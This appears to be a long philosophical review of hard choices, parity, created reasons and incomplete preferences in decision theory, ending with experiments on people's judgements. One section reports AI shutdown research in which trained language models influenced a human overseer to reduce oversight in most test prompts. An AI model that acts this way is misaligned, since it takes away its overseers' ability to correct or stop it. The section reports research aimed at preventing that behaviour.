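In Raz's example, a diner can have a pear or a banana. The two are incomparable, and the diner wants the pear. Raz denies that wanting something is a reason to have it, so the want doesn't count when comparing the fruits. But he holds that once the comparison has left both fruits eligible, the want makes it rational to choose the pear.

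In *Hard Choices*, Chang answers with the dilemma she poses for anyone who claims to choose rationally between strictly incomparable options. If the want mattered from the start, perhaps because the diner would enjoy the pear more for wanting it, he is now counting it twice, and he could just as well double-count the banana's benefit for his potassium deficiency. If the want did not matter at the start, counting it now turns the choice into a different one, in which the pear is better.

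Raz can reply that a choice is rational if there is a reason for it and no stronger overall reason against it. Chang comes close to stating this reply in a footnote. The taste of the pear then makes it rational to choose the pear, and the want only explains why the diner took that fruit and not the other. Nothing is counted twice, because the want adds nothing to the case for the pear. But the diner can then never say he had most reason to choose it. When people do conclude this about a hard choice, Raz would have to say that they have either noticed a reason they had missed or mistaken their own resolve for a reason.

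I think accepting this is worth considering, at least for the clinic. The manager can tell patients that plan A treats more people and admit that plan B was just as defensible. That explanation would be honest and needs no new kind of reason. Chang also cites research by Nakao and colleagues, who found that people's brain activity when they follow external reasons differs from their brain activity when they choose by some internal state. But Raz also separates reasons from the will, so the finding fits his account as well as hers.

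### The bootstrapping objection

If willing creates reasons, an agent can apparently justify a choice just by making it. The philosopher Michael Bratman pressed this bootstrapping objection in the theory of intention. If intending to do something gave a person a reason to do it, someone who made a foolish decision would gain a reason to carry it out simply by having made it. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang (2020) accepts the objection as it applies to intentions, and cites Bratman in calling the problems with treating them as reasons insurmountable.

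Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, considers defending Chang's account of commitments by appealing to consistency. Suppose that a manager who commits to equal access comes to believe that she ought to post plan B. It is irrational to believe that one ought to do something and not intend to do it. But if this gave her a reason to post plan B, an unfounded belief would have created a reason. Niko Kolodny avoids this result by denying that such requirements give anyone reasons. John Broome gives the requirement "wide scope", so that it applies to the belief and the intention together, and the manager can satisfy it either by intending to post plan B or by dropping the belief. Neither solution gives her a reason to post plan B.

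Chang doesn't need consistency, because on her view the act of will is the ground of the reason. She can answer the most alarming version of the bootstrapping objection with the rule she used against the Mafioso, which leaves the foolish decision unjustified. If plans A and B are on a par, the manager was free to choose either before she committed, so her commitment doesn't permit anything bad.

A milder version of the objection remains. The manager can give herself most reason for plan A by committing to patient numbers, or most reason for plan B by committing to equal access. Since she can create a reason for whichever plan she leans towards, that reason can't have guided her towards it. Chang grants that no reason governs the act of willing, but she can add that the manager wills a feature of a plan rather than the plan itself. A commitment to equal access would also affect decisions about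 opening hours and hiring interpreters, so it involves more than just picking a plan. This reply is weaker when the feature belongs to only one option and will never come up again.

Chang also loosened the limit in 2020, allowing agents to create reasons wherever the reasons at stake have no common unit, even if those on one side are stronger. Her example is a choice between saving five lives and saving one. If only the number of lives matters, the reasons for saving the five are exactly five times as great, so the agent can't create reasons. If moral goodness matters, the agent can, because no scale measures the difference. Since few choices come with a scale, she concludes that people can create reasons nearly all the time.

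This makes her account depend much more on her earlier rule that a commitment never reverses what the given reasons favour. It is also unclear why the lack of a unit should leave anything open. No unit measures a lifetime achievement against a slice of pie, yet the choice between them is already settled, and at most the size of the gap is open.

### Commitments that nobody could break

Schaab's own objection is that nobody could fail to act on a reason of Chang's kind. Suppose the manager commits to equal access on Monday and posts plan A on Tuesday. Chang allows people to end a commitment at will. By posting plan A, the manager seems to have stopped willing that access be a reason, so it no longer is one. She hasn't acted against her commitment, because she no longer has one. Schaab doubts that something is a reason at all if an agent can't conceivably fail to act on it. It looks more like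 a psychological force that makes plan A harder to choose.

Chang can point out that the manager may have raised expectations among her staff in the meantime. Schaab replies that this shows only that the manager can be at fault for disappointing them, not for failing to do what she committed to.

Schaab's remedy comes from Stephen Darwall's work on accountability. Suppose Arnold is standing on Bella's foot. He has a reason to move because he is making her worse off, and another because she is entitled to demand that he move. He is at fault if he ignores her demand, unless she waives it. Schaab agrees with Chang that commitment is an act of will, but he thinks the act is making this kind of demand on oneself. A manager who posts plan A has then failed to keep her commitment unless she first released herself from it.

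This change affects which reasons a person can morally create. On Schaab's account, commitments create obligations to oneself, and a person can only make demands on herself that she could justify to everyone as an equal. Suppose Jane is torn between painting and banking, and wills the chance to disappoint poor loan applicants to be her reason for becoming a banker. Chang's rule lets this reason decide the choice, because both careers are permissible and her given reasons have run out. Schaab's account excludes it. Similarly, if the clinic manager chose plan A because it inconvenienced a group she disliked, a rule that checks only whether the chosen plan was permissible would allow it.

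Chang's best reply to the original objection is that people have lapses. Someone who stands behind losing weight can eat a slice of cake without having changed her mind about her health. Schaab grants that committing and deciding may be different acts, but thinks Chang's theory doesn't explain how they differ. His own theory has a related problem, because the manager who binds herself can also release herself, and if she does so a second before posting plan A, she is not at fault at all. Critics of duties to oneself have long doubted that people can bind themselves in this way.

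### Values and principles in place of the will

Promising is the most familiar case of creating a reason by saying so. Philosophers call such capacities normative powers, and many explain them by something other than the will. Chang wrote her 2020 paper for a symposium on these powers with Victor Tadros. She summarises his view as being that deontic values, such as rights and duties, can explain them.

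Chang considers several explanations of this general type. The rules of a social practice can't create reasons by themselves, because thieves have a rule against informing on each other and it gives them no reason to keep quiet. A moral principle is a better explanation. Neil MacCormick held that a promise obliges the person who makes it because it leads someone else to rely on it. David Owens appeals to our interest in being able to oblige other people. Chang replies that only valuable interests could ground such a power, since our interest in getting ahead of the neighbours plainly doesn't, and this makes Owens's explanation one about values.

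Seana Shiffrin argues that morally valuable relationships would be impossible without the power to promise. Chang recalls the philosopher James Griffin saying that he hadn't made a promise since he was twelve and made arrangements with people instead. Raz holds that a normative power exists if it is good, all things considered, that people have it. Chang objects that nobody can know in advance how badly people will use a power, so on Raz's view nobody could know whether it exists.

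Her general objection is that on all these explanations a promise only triggers a reason, as a punch does. People are as free to choose whom to punch as they are to choose what to promise, so on these explanations our reasons aren't "up to us" in any special way.

The complaint has force only if there is a special freedom to explain. Tadros or Raz could answer that people have only the ordinary freedom to act, and that their acts affect what they ought to do. All sides can accept that the clinic manager would give herself a reason for plan B by promising a patients' group that access will come first. They disagree only about whether she could give herself a reason by committing in private.

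Chang has another argument against the view that rationality consists in recognising reasons and responding to them. She writes that, on this view, an AI might count as a rational agent if it had a large enough database of reasons and suitable responses to learn from. This argument will persuade only readers who are already sure that such an AI would not be rational.

### The argument from reasonable disagreement

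Davia and Dalsotto also defend created reasons. Davia, in *A Defense of Hybrid Voluntarism*, traces some reasons to facts independent of anyone's mind and others to acts of will, but none to desires, whereas Chang leaves room for desires among the given reasons. Dalsotto (2026), in *Externalism about Reasons and the Problem of Reasonable Disagreement*, argues that created reasons explain how two sincere and well-informed people can disagree without either being wrong. If one commits to family life and the other to public service, each then has most reason to do something different. Dalsotto thinks one of them would have to be mistaken if facts supplied all reasons.

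That last step needs more argument. Raz thinks that facts about value supply our reasons but often leave several options eligible. He can say that both people chose permissibly without adding anything further.

Dalsotto also answers three objections to Chang's view, with mixed success. The first is that an ungrounded commitment is as arbitrary as a coin toss. Dalsotto replies that someone who commits is answering the question of what kind of person to be, and that her values and projects bear on the answer. But if those values favour one commitment, they look like reasons she should have weighed at the start, and if they don't, the commitment is still arbitrary. This is very close to the dilemma Chang put to Raz. Dalsotto also draws on Sarah Paul and Jennifer Morton, who he says treat commitments as plans in Bratman's sense. This reopens the bootstrapping objection, because plans are a kind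 of intention.

The second objection is that a person who commits to a feature she has already weighed counts it twice, so that a higher salary gives her two reasons to take a job. Dalsotto concedes that this has real force but replies, crediting Jeff Behrends, that a created reason changes the agent's relation to a consideration without adding to its weight. Chang, however, writes in her 2020 paper that someone with both a value-based and a will-based reason to lose ten pounds has greater reason to do so than someone with only the value-based one. Dalsotto also needs created reasons to tip the balance, and it is hard to see how they could if they have no weight.

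The third objection is that committing to one option would make it irrational to take the other a moment later. Dalsotto replies that the rejected option keeps all the support it had, and that a sudden reversal is irrational mainly because of the expectations and investments that have built up since the commitment. This reply fits ordinary experience, but with it Dalsotto concedes much of Schaab's point, since the commitment itself does little to keep the agent from switching.

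### Unfinished ends, and Sartre's student

Some philosophers, among them Henry Richardson and Elijah Millgram, think we work out what our ends are by deliberating. On this view, reasons that seem to have run out may only be underspecified. "Equal access" could mean that every group has the same chance of an appointment, or that people who can't go anywhere else are seen first. Plan B's score of 6 depended on one of these readings. If the manager thinks about why the clinic exists and settles on the other reading, plan B may turn out to be clearly better. She would have worked out what she was aiming at, without learning new facts or making something a reason by willing it.

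This would explain why it makes sense to go on deliberating when all the facts are known, which Chang explained by an act of will. But ends can usually be specified in more than one way. Another manager could spell out "treating many patients" so that plan A wins. If there is a reason to favour one specification, the reasons had not run out. Otherwise, the manager faces the same kind of hard choice again, between specifications.

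A defender can answer that a specification has to fit with everything else the agent pursues, which rules out many specifications. Sometimes only one will remain, but this isn't guaranteed. The approach probably explains some choices that people resolve by thinking, and Chang could agree that in those cases the given reasons did more to settle the choice than the agent first saw.

Jean-Paul Sartre, by contrast, denies that any reasons or values exist before the choice. His student, whose mother has already lost one son to the war, therefore has no reasons or values to weigh or specify. As *Hard Choices* presents the view, the student chooses as an existential agent rather than a rational one, so his choice can't be rational or irrational.

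The example makes this hard to believe. The student is torn because his mother's grief and the fight against the occupation both seem to matter already. If nothing counted in favour of anything, he would have no more cause to hesitate between these two options than between either of them and a day at the beach. A follower of Sartre could say that they matter because of choices the student made earlier, such as trying to be a good son. But then his past choices give him reasons now, which brings the view closer to Chang's. Sartre's view fits the clinic example worst, because sick patients need treatment whatever the manager has chosen.

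### When picking is acceptable

If reasons can run out, we still need to know when an agent may simply pick. Understanding what makes a hard choice hard would help, and Sergio Tenenbaum discusses this in *The Hardness of the Practical Might* (2024) and in a reply to Chang, *The Hard Things about Hard Choices?* (2024). Dalsotto retells Tenenbaum's case of Maria, who has spent years advising colleagues on early retirement, has concluded that their options were on a par, and now has to decide about her own retirement.

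An adviser's own options may be on a par, just as those of the people she advised were. Telling them so completed her work as an adviser, but recognizing the same thing about her own options still leaves her with a decision to make. This suggests that the difficulty people feel comes not only from parity but also from having to act on the choice and live with it.

Chang can reply that she uses "hard" to describe how the options relate, not how the choice feels. In *Hard Choices* she sets aside choices that are merely painful, such as cutting off an arm to save one's life, and allows that choosing a toaster oven can be hard in her sense. Her reply is consistent, but it means that calling a choice hard doesn't tell anyone how long to deliberate, since the choice of a toaster oven can be hard without deserving a week of reflection.

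Chrisoula Andreou reads the small improvement test differently. According to Chang, Andreou takes the judgment that neither option is better to mean that both belong to the same category, as two schedules might both be good. The clinic then gets a good schedule whichever one the agent picks, but one may still be better than the other, as with Chang's example of two B essays. An agent that picks as soon as both schedules count as "good" may therefore miss a difference that closer comparison would have found.

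Chang's own position on picking is unclear, because she allows drifting between careers that are on a par but calls flipping a coin between them "intrinsically irrational". In one of her examples in *Hard Choices*, someone drifts into a hairstyle by taking whatever the salon is offering that day. This is very close to a coin toss, so the difference can't be that a drifter at least responds to some feature of the option.

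The context suggests a better explanation, since Chang mentions the coin while arguing that the careers are not equally good, and in her scheme a coin toss is the fitting response to equally good options. Perhaps the coin-tosser's fault is to treat the options as equal when they aren't, whereas a drifter need not take any view on whether they are. But then the mistake is the false belief rather than the use of a coin. A manager who knows that her plans are on a par, and flips a coin because the schedule is due, does not make this mistake. Her coin toss may even be compatible with the word "intrinsically", since the deadline has nothing to do with the merits of the plans.

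Without some such reading, Chang's claim is too strong. Sorbet and pie are on a par in her main example, so the claim would make it intrinsically irrational to flip a coin over dessert, yet in 2009 she allowed a diner to pick.

An agent should still not treat options on a par as if they were tied, and this narrower rule is more useful. Software that records plans A and B as tied must rank A+, a slightly improved version of A, above B. If it records them as on a par instead, it can choose B at random and keep that choice when A+ appears.

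### What happened when the manager chose plan A

Suppose the manager posts plan A and next month faces the same two plans with the same forecasts. The accounts differ about what she did the first time and how it bears on her second choice.

| Account | What happened the first time | Where she stands next month |
|---|---|---|
| Raz | Both plans were eligible, and she wanted plan A | She may post either plan |
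| Chang, if she committed | She made patient numbers a will-based reason, which gave her most reason to post plan A | She has most reason to post plan A for as long as she wills it |
| Chang, if she drifted | She chose plan A without standing behind any feature of it | She may post either plan, or commit |
| Schaab | She demanded of herself that she put patient numbers first | She fails herself if she posts plan B without releasing herself first |
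| Specification of ends | She worked out what the clinic's objectives amount to, and plan A served them better | Plan A is still better, unless she has reason to rethink the objectives |
| Sartre | She chose, and no reason or value came before the choice | She has to choose again, with nothing to bind her |

Patients who lose out under plan A could object differently in each case. If she specified the clinic's ends, they can say she misunderstood what the clinic is for, and they may be right. If she committed, they can say she should have stood for something else, but not that she overlooked a reason to. If she simply wanted plan A, they can ask why her wants should decide who gets an appointment.

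## What formal decision theory allows an agent with incomplete preferences

Under expected utility theory, the standard formal account of rational choice, a rational agent acts as though it assigned a number to every outcome and chose the option with the highest number on average. An agent that leaves plans A and B unranked violates completeness, one of the theory's axioms. Some decision theorists think this makes the agent irrational, because a series of offers can leave it worse off by its own standards. If they are right, a competent AI agent should never leave two options unranked.

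### Choosing when no option is best

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished optimal options from maximal ones. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option, and maximal if no other available option is better. When an agent can rank or tie every pair, every maximal option is also optimal. In the clinic, where the permissible weights on patients treated run from 0.4 to 0.6, neither plan is at least as good as the other, so neither is optimal, but both are maximal. An agent can therefore post either plan if it accepts a maximal schedule, but would never post one if it held out for an optimal schedule.

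Maximality also permits some options a manager might not expect. Suppose a compromise, plan D, scores 5.1 on both objectives, so its total is 5.1 at every weight. It beats plan A at a weight of 0.4 and plan B at a weight of 0.5, so neither is better than plan D, and plan D is maximal. Yet plan D never has the highest total, because at every permissible weight either plan A or plan B totals more than 5.14.

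The philosopher Isaac Levi used a stricter test, on which an option is admissible only if it comes first on at least one permissible ranking. Plan D fails. If several options pass, Levi let the agent choose among them by a secondary criterion, such as how bad each option's worst possible result would be. The clinic might compare how well plans A and B would cope if a doctor fell ill. If plan B would cope better, the agent can post it without deciding how much access matters compared with patient numbers.

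This suits software because a designer can write down the secondary criterion in advance and patients can inspect it. But the order of the steps matters. Levi's first test eliminates Plan D even if that plan would handle a doctor's illness better than either alternative.

### Two permitted swaps that leave the agent worse off

Both tests deal with a single choice. Now suppose the agent already has plan A+ in place, the version that scores 8.1 for patients treated, and the regional health office offers to exchange it for plan B. Neither plan is better, so the agent may accept. The office then offers to exchange plan B for plan A, which scores 8. Neither of these is better either, so the agent may accept again. It ends up with plan A, which is worse than plan A+ at every permissible weight.

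Decision theorists call such a series of offers a money pump because the victim in the original examples pays a little money at each step. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces the two-swap version to Chang. He assumes that the agent knows in advance what the offers will be, since losing to someone better informed isn't irrational. He concedes that this pump is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the agent might stop at plan B. But an agent that makes both swaps gives up something it could have kept, and Gustafsson asks which swap was the mistake.

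Gustafsson argues that the second swap can't be the irrational one. By then plan A+ is no longer available, and the agent should compare only the options it can still get, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. Wlodek Rabinowicz has suggested that perhaps neither swap is irrational, although the pair is. A weight of 0.4 supports the first swap and a weight of 0.6 supports the second, but no permissible weight supports ending up with plan A instead of plan A+. Gustafsson replies that nobody chooses a whole sequence at once, so a rule against a sequence can't guide an agent unless it forbids one of the choices in that sequence.

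Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later, so the first swap is irrational even if the agent then stops at plan B. He concludes that agents should not give up an option for a later choice that might leave them with a worse version of it and can't get them anything better.

An agent that takes this precaution avoids the two-swap pump, but Gustafsson constructs a longer pump that exploits the precaution. In a version set in a clinic, the agent holds plan A+ and receives up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the series.

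| Offer | If the agent accepts, it gets | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan A (8 for patients treated) | It receives offer 2 |
| 2 | A worse version of plan A (7.9 for patients treated) | It receives offer 3 |
| 3 | Plan B (6 for access) | It receives offer 4 |
| 4 | A worse version of plan B (5.9 for access) | It keeps plan A+ |

The agent works backwards from the last offer:

1. At offer 4, neither plan A+ nor the worse version of plan B is better, so the agent might take either.
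2. At offer 3, refusing might therefore leave it with the worse version of plan B, and can't get it anything better than plan B. The precaution requires it to accept plan B.
3. At offer 2, the agent foresees that refusing leads to plan B. Neither plan B nor the worse version of plan A is better, so it might accept or refuse.
4. At offer 1, refusing might therefore leave it with the worse version of plan A, and can't get it anything better than plan A. The precaution requires it to accept plan A.

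The agent accepts the first offer and gives up plan A+ for plan A, although it could have kept plan A+ by refusing all four offers. In the two-swap pump the agent was free to stop, but here the precaution forces it to make the trade. Gustafsson concludes that incomplete preferences are irrational.

To meet his requirement, an agent with complete preferences needs only a procedure that would rank or tie any two options if it compared them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. A manager who simply hasn't compared two plans yet doesn't have incomplete preferences in his sense, and she may not have them if she would reach a preference whenever she thought the plans through. The argument concerns pairs that would stay unranked after the comparison.

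### Remembering what the agent turned down

Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that money-pump arguments prove less than many people in AI safety have supposed. Unlike theorems, these arguments rest on substantive assumptions, and he thinks one of the crucial ones is probably false. He suggests that an agent with incomplete preferences could refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down.

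In the two-swap pump, the agent that took plan B turned down plan A+. Plan A is worse than plan A+, so the agent refuses plan A and keeps plan B. The policy also defeats the four-offer pump. An agent that reached offer 2 would have turned down plan A, so it would refuse the worse version of plan A. At offer 4 it would refuse the worse version of plan B, having turned down plan B. Refusing offer 1 can then lead only to plan A+, which is better than plan A, or to plan B, which is no worse, so the agent no longer has a reason to accept plan A as a precaution.

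But memory doesn't protect against every loss. Suppose the agent starts with plan A, may swap it for plan B, and may then swap plan B for plan A+. If it refuses the first swap, it keeps plan A when it could have had plan A+. To avoid this, it has to consider future choices as well as past ones. Thornley has since proposed the Caprice Rule, under which the agent rules out any sequence of choices that leads to a worse result than another available sequence, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

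Gustafsson considers several such policies. If the agent changes its preferences to escape the pump, he takes this as a sign that something was wrong with the original ones. The agent could instead keep its preferences and stick to a plan unless it prefers to leave it. He agrees that this would block his argument if rationality required the agent to stick to the plan, but he sees nothing irrational in leaving it. An agent that has plan B and is offered plan A prefers neither, and the earlier chance to have plan A+ doesn't affect what it can get now.

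This objection concerns what rationality requires, and it has much less force against a design. A designer only needs the agent to refuse plan A when the offer comes, and can write that refusal into the software. Gustafsson's own precaution also has the awkward consequence of forbidding the first swap even to an agent that is certain it will stop at plan B. He acknowledges that this may seem puzzling, and defends it by appealing again to the principle that only the remaining options matter. Thornley's policy violates that principle, so each side's case rests on a premise the other rejects.

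### Whether a history of refusals amounts to a preference

An agent that refuses plan A because it once turned down plan A+ behaves, at that moment, just like an agent that prefers plan B to plan A. If each refusal adds another restriction, the agent may gradually come to act as if it had complete preferences. Writers on AI safety call this trammelling. The policy that protects the agent from exploitation might therefore also remove the incomplete preferences that a designer wanted it to keep.

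Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* (2023) contains a rule meant to avoid exploitation without completing the agent's preferences. As one participant in the discussion of the post understood it, the agent first picks one of several permissible plans, then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan. The objection was that this merely "frontloads" the trammelling. The reply was that several plans are permissible at the start and none is mandatory, which is the feature a designer concerned with shutdown needs.

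In the clinic example, refusing a plan because of past choices differs from preferring another plan. After swapping plan A+ for plan B, the agent refuses plan A. But if the office offers plan A+ again, the agent may take it, because plan A+ isn't worse than anything it has turned down. An agent that preferred plan B to plan A+ would refuse it. Two copies of the agent with the same objectives could also end up refusing different plans, because one happened to take plan B at the first offer and the other kept plan A+.

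Still, the restrictions accumulate. Once the agent has turned down an unusually good version of plan A, it will refuse every ordinary version, and over a long series of offers this will look much like a settled preference for plan B. The simple policy can also leave the agent with no permitted option. Suppose it turned down plan A+ last year, and plan B has since become impossible because a nurse has left. If plan A is now the best schedule available, the policy forbids it because it is worse than plan A+. A usable version needs a rule for when an old refusal stops counting. A shorter memory keeps the agent's preferences from filling in as much, but it also gives the agent less protection.

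### What a commitment would add

A commitment could also block the second swap. Suppose the agent commits to equal access when it swaps plan A+ for plan B. On Chang's account, it may then have most reason to keep plan B, and swapping it for plan A would go against that reason. This answers Gustafsson's question about what could be wrong with taking plan A. The complaint about sunk costs doesn't apply, because the agent now has a reason to keep plan B that doesn't depend on the loss of plan A+. The commitment is more restrictive than Thornley's policy, since it would normally stop the agent from returning to plan A+ as well.

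But Chang allows an agent to drop a commitment at any moment. If the agent drops this one after the first swap, it can end up with plan A without having acted against any reason it had at the time. On Chang's view, having picked plan B over plan A+ may still count against switching to plan A, but this protection comes from the agent's past choices and would exist even if it had never made a commitment.

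A designer could make an AI agent less vulnerable to money pumps by making its commitments hard to drop. The protection would come from this added constraint, which is not part of Chang's account of commitment.

### Hare's puzzle about hidden options

Incomplete preferences also cause trouble in a single choice when the agent doesn't know exactly what it is choosing. Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) starts with an agent who has no preference between two options, and still has none after a small improvement to whichever one is improved. Hare calls this insensitivity to mild sweetening.

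A clinic example can illustrate his puzzle, known as opaque sweetening. A colleague tosses a fair coin to decide which of two folders gets plan A and which gets plan B. She then slightly improves whichever plan is in the left folder. The agent has to adopt the plan in one folder without opening either. Plan B+ is plan B with its access score raised from 6 to 6.1.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
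| Left folder | Plan A+ | Plan B+ |
| Right folder | Plan B | Plan A |

One rule, which decision theorists call prospectism, compares options by their overall chances of each outcome. The left folder gives an even chance of plan A+ or plan B+, and the right folder gives an even chance of plan A or plan B. Under this rule, the agent should choose the left folder because it offers the same gamble with both prizes improved. Hare's "Take the Sugar" is named for this answer, with the sugar standing for the improvement.

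A competing rule compares the folders one state at a time. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between plan A+ and plan B, and the agent has no preference. If it landed tails, the choice is between plan B+ and plan A, and again the agent has no preference. Since it would have no preference after opening the folders, however the coin landed, it seems free to choose either folder while they are closed. Adam Bales and colleagues reject prospectism and defend a weak state-by-state principle.

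At every permissible weight, the left folder's average total is 0.05 higher than the right folder's. The averages are 5.15 and 5.10 at a weight of 0.4, and 5.45 and 5.40 at 0.6. For the right folder to come out ahead in both states, the agent would have to use different weights in each, such as 0.4 after heads and 0.6 after tails, but a coin toss is no reason to change how much access matters.

This calculation works only if incomparability comes from a range of acceptable weights. Someone who agrees with Chang that no such numbers lie behind the comparison can't appeal to the lead of 0.05, and for them comparing the folders state by state remains a stronger argument. They still have to explain why the agent should pass up an improvement it is certain to get by choosing the left folder.

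*Hard Choices Made Harder* presents several individually plausible constraints on how agents with incomplete preferences should choose, and shows that no decision theory can satisfy them all. The designer of such an agent therefore has to give up at least one of them, though the result doesn't show that an agent should have complete preferences. The result concerns ambivalence, which is a psychological state, and not parity between the options themselves.

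### Agents trained to lack a preference

Researchers have also begun to train agents with incomplete preferences. They hope to solve the shutdown problem, which is how to make capable AI agents that won't resist being turned off. Several theorems suggest that agents with complete preferences often have an incentive to prevent or cause their own shutdown. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) try to avoid these theorems by dropping the assumption of completeness.

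One proposal is to give an agent preferences between courses of events in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between those in which it runs for different lengths of time. The proposal defines preference by behaviour: an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

If an agent has no preference between a short run and each of two long runs, but prefers one long run to the other, the small improvement test shows that it isn't treating the short run as tied with both. If it were, it would also treat the two long runs as tied with each other.

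The training method uses gridworlds, which are small grids of cells where the agent moves around collecting coins of different values. Each grid contains a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times in a series, and in each run the reward for a coin is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is how often the agent has already chosen this run length in the series, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of available lengths, c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could collect at this length. Take λ = 0.9 and two available lengths. If the agent chose the short length in its first two runs, the factor in front of c/m in the third is 0.9 for another short run and about 1.11 for a long one, so it earns more by switching. But the agent can't observe or remember which lengths it chose earlier, and so can't alternate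 on purpose. Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is to choose between the lengths at random, with equal probability, and then collect as much as it can at the length chosen.

They measure usefulness, the share of the available coin value that the agent collects given the length it chose, and neutrality, how random its choice of length is. With two lengths, neutrality runs from 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one to 1 for an agent that chooses each with equal probability. Their 2024 experiments used very simple agents. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and to Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model that answered written versions of the task. They tested these agents on grids and prompts that had not appeared in training.

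| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, one example grid | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Neural network, PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Neural network, A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The new reward made the simple agents slightly less useful, but the neural networks became more useful on unfamiliar grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice helped keep the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

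The language model's choices are the clearest sign of a gap in its preferences. In 1,000 test prompts, it pressed the button and took the more valuable coin 436 times, and left the button alone and took the less valuable coin 564 times. Whichever length it chose, it always took the best option of that length. The more valuable coin was worth between 1 and 25 points more, yet the model's choices between the two lengths were close to random. If it had been indifferent between the lengths, it should have chosen the more valuable coin.

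These results show that trained agents can have incomplete preferences, in this behavioural sense, and still be competent. Each agent learned from a single reward number, like those discussed earlier, but the reward depended on a whole series of runs, and an agent that can't remember the series does best by choosing at random within each run. The agent could also be said to have complete preferences, with an even gamble between the lengths ranked highest. That may be a fair description of the training objective, but it doesn't help to predict a single choice between a short run and a long one.

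The evidence about shutdown is weaker. Cullen and colleagues gave their language models 100 prompts in which they could influence a human overseer and so reduce oversight. Models trained with the ordinary reward did so 91% of the time, compared with 47% for models trained with the new reward. The drop is large, but choosing at random would also produce a rate near one half. In theory, an agent that is neutral about when it shuts down should never sacrifice anything to change the timing. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that did so to someone who decides by flipping a coin and then pays to bias it. The 47% may mean that the models carried over the habit of choosing at random from training, but not the more careful behaviour the theory predicts.

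A later version of the work, from July 2026, used the larger models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cullen and colleagues report that the training roughly halved the agents' probability of influencing shutdown in unfamiliar tests and nearly eliminated the cases where such influence was most likely. Their tasks remain simple, and they have not yet tested whether the agents behave as the theory predicts when the outcomes of their actions are uncertain.

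The theory also implies an answer to Hare's puzzle. Suppose that the left folder holds improved versions of a short run and a long run, the right folder holds the originals, and a coin toss has determined which run goes with which state. Neutrality+, the condition that Cullen and colleagues hope their agents will satisfy under uncertainty, requires the agent to take the left folder. Under the state-by-state rule, the agent could take either.

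*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a stronger claim for incomplete preferences. It treats shutdown as part of a game in which an AI system tries to satisfy a person's preferences, and pairs each action with an instruction to shut down or not. One of its conditions is that preferences between actions should not depend on preferences about shutdown, and vice versa. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the more modest claim that neutrality removes one source of resistance to shutdown.

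This training method works because the agent forgets its earlier choices, but the clinic would need an agent that remembers them, since Thornley's protection against money pumps depends on that memory. A scheduling agent that chose at random between unranked plans and kept no record would go from plan A+ to plan B and then to plan A one time in four. A designer could restore the agent's memory after training, but the experiments so far don't show whether an agent trained to choose at random would then use that memory to refuse the second swap.

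## Experiments on how people handle incomparable options

The arguments so far rely heavily on what philosophers think people would say about careers, desserts and similar choices. Some researchers have put such questions to ordinary people. Some tested whether people treat options as incomparable at all, and others tested whether choosing an option changes how much people like it. Such a change might seem to support the claim that agents can create reasons by committing.

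### Testing the small improvement judgements

In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) asked 99 paid participants on Mechanical Turk to compare a successful career as a lawyer with a successful career as an artist, and 42 answered that neither was better. When two days of holiday were added to the law career, 33 of the 42 still said that neither was better. Another 97 people compared careers at two similar law firms. When one firm then offered the extra holiday, 85% of those who had at first found neither firm better chose it. Most of the 42 probably did not think law and art equally good, because if they had, the extra holiday should have tipped them towards law, as it tipped most people towards the firm that offered it.

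These answers cover lines 1 and 3 of the small improvement argument. The results were surprising for line 2, which says that the improved option is better than its own original and seems too obvious to test. Messerli and Reuter's second study used evenings with friends and sport. Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, then asked people to name their own pairs of drinks, events, university courses or countries to live in.

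| Choice | Improvement to one option | Still found neither better | Of these, preferred the improved option to its original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law or art | Two days of holiday | 79% (33 people) | 61% |
| Friends or sport | One dollar | 60% (about 24) | 71% |
| Two drinks | 5% discount | 38% (21) | 29% |
| Two events | 5% discount | 37% (14) | 21% |
| Two courses | 5% discount | 51% (29) | 59% |
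| Two countries, for 1 year | One dollar a week | 47% (39) | 33% |
| Two countries, for 25 years | One dollar a week | 54% (42) | 52% |

Only 20 of the 99 people who compared law with art accepted all three lines, mainly because more than half preferred one career from the start. Messerli and Reuter say that those who accepted all three violated transitivity, but the principle they violated holds only if every pair of options is ranked or tied. Someone who thinks law and art are on a par would reject that principle, so accepting all three lines needn't be irrational.

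The low figures for drinks and events are puzzling, since a discounted drink seems plainly better than the same drink at full price. When Reuter and Messerli asked 103 other people to compare only the discounted and full-price options, 85% to 91% said the discounted one was better, so the hard comparison that came first must have affected the original answers. Drawing on the philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh, they suggest that people who have just compared two different drinks sort them into coarse grades, as a teacher does with essays, and that a few cents don't change the grade. Some of the original participants may have considered the drinks equally good on that scale, and others may have just repeated their previous answer.

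Reuter and Messerli conclude that most people accept all three lines only when the choice is important, but the evidence for this is thin. A 5% discount is worth much more on a degree than on a coffee, and a dollar a week adds up to far more over 25 years than over one. The difference between the two country groups could also be due to chance (p = 0.08).

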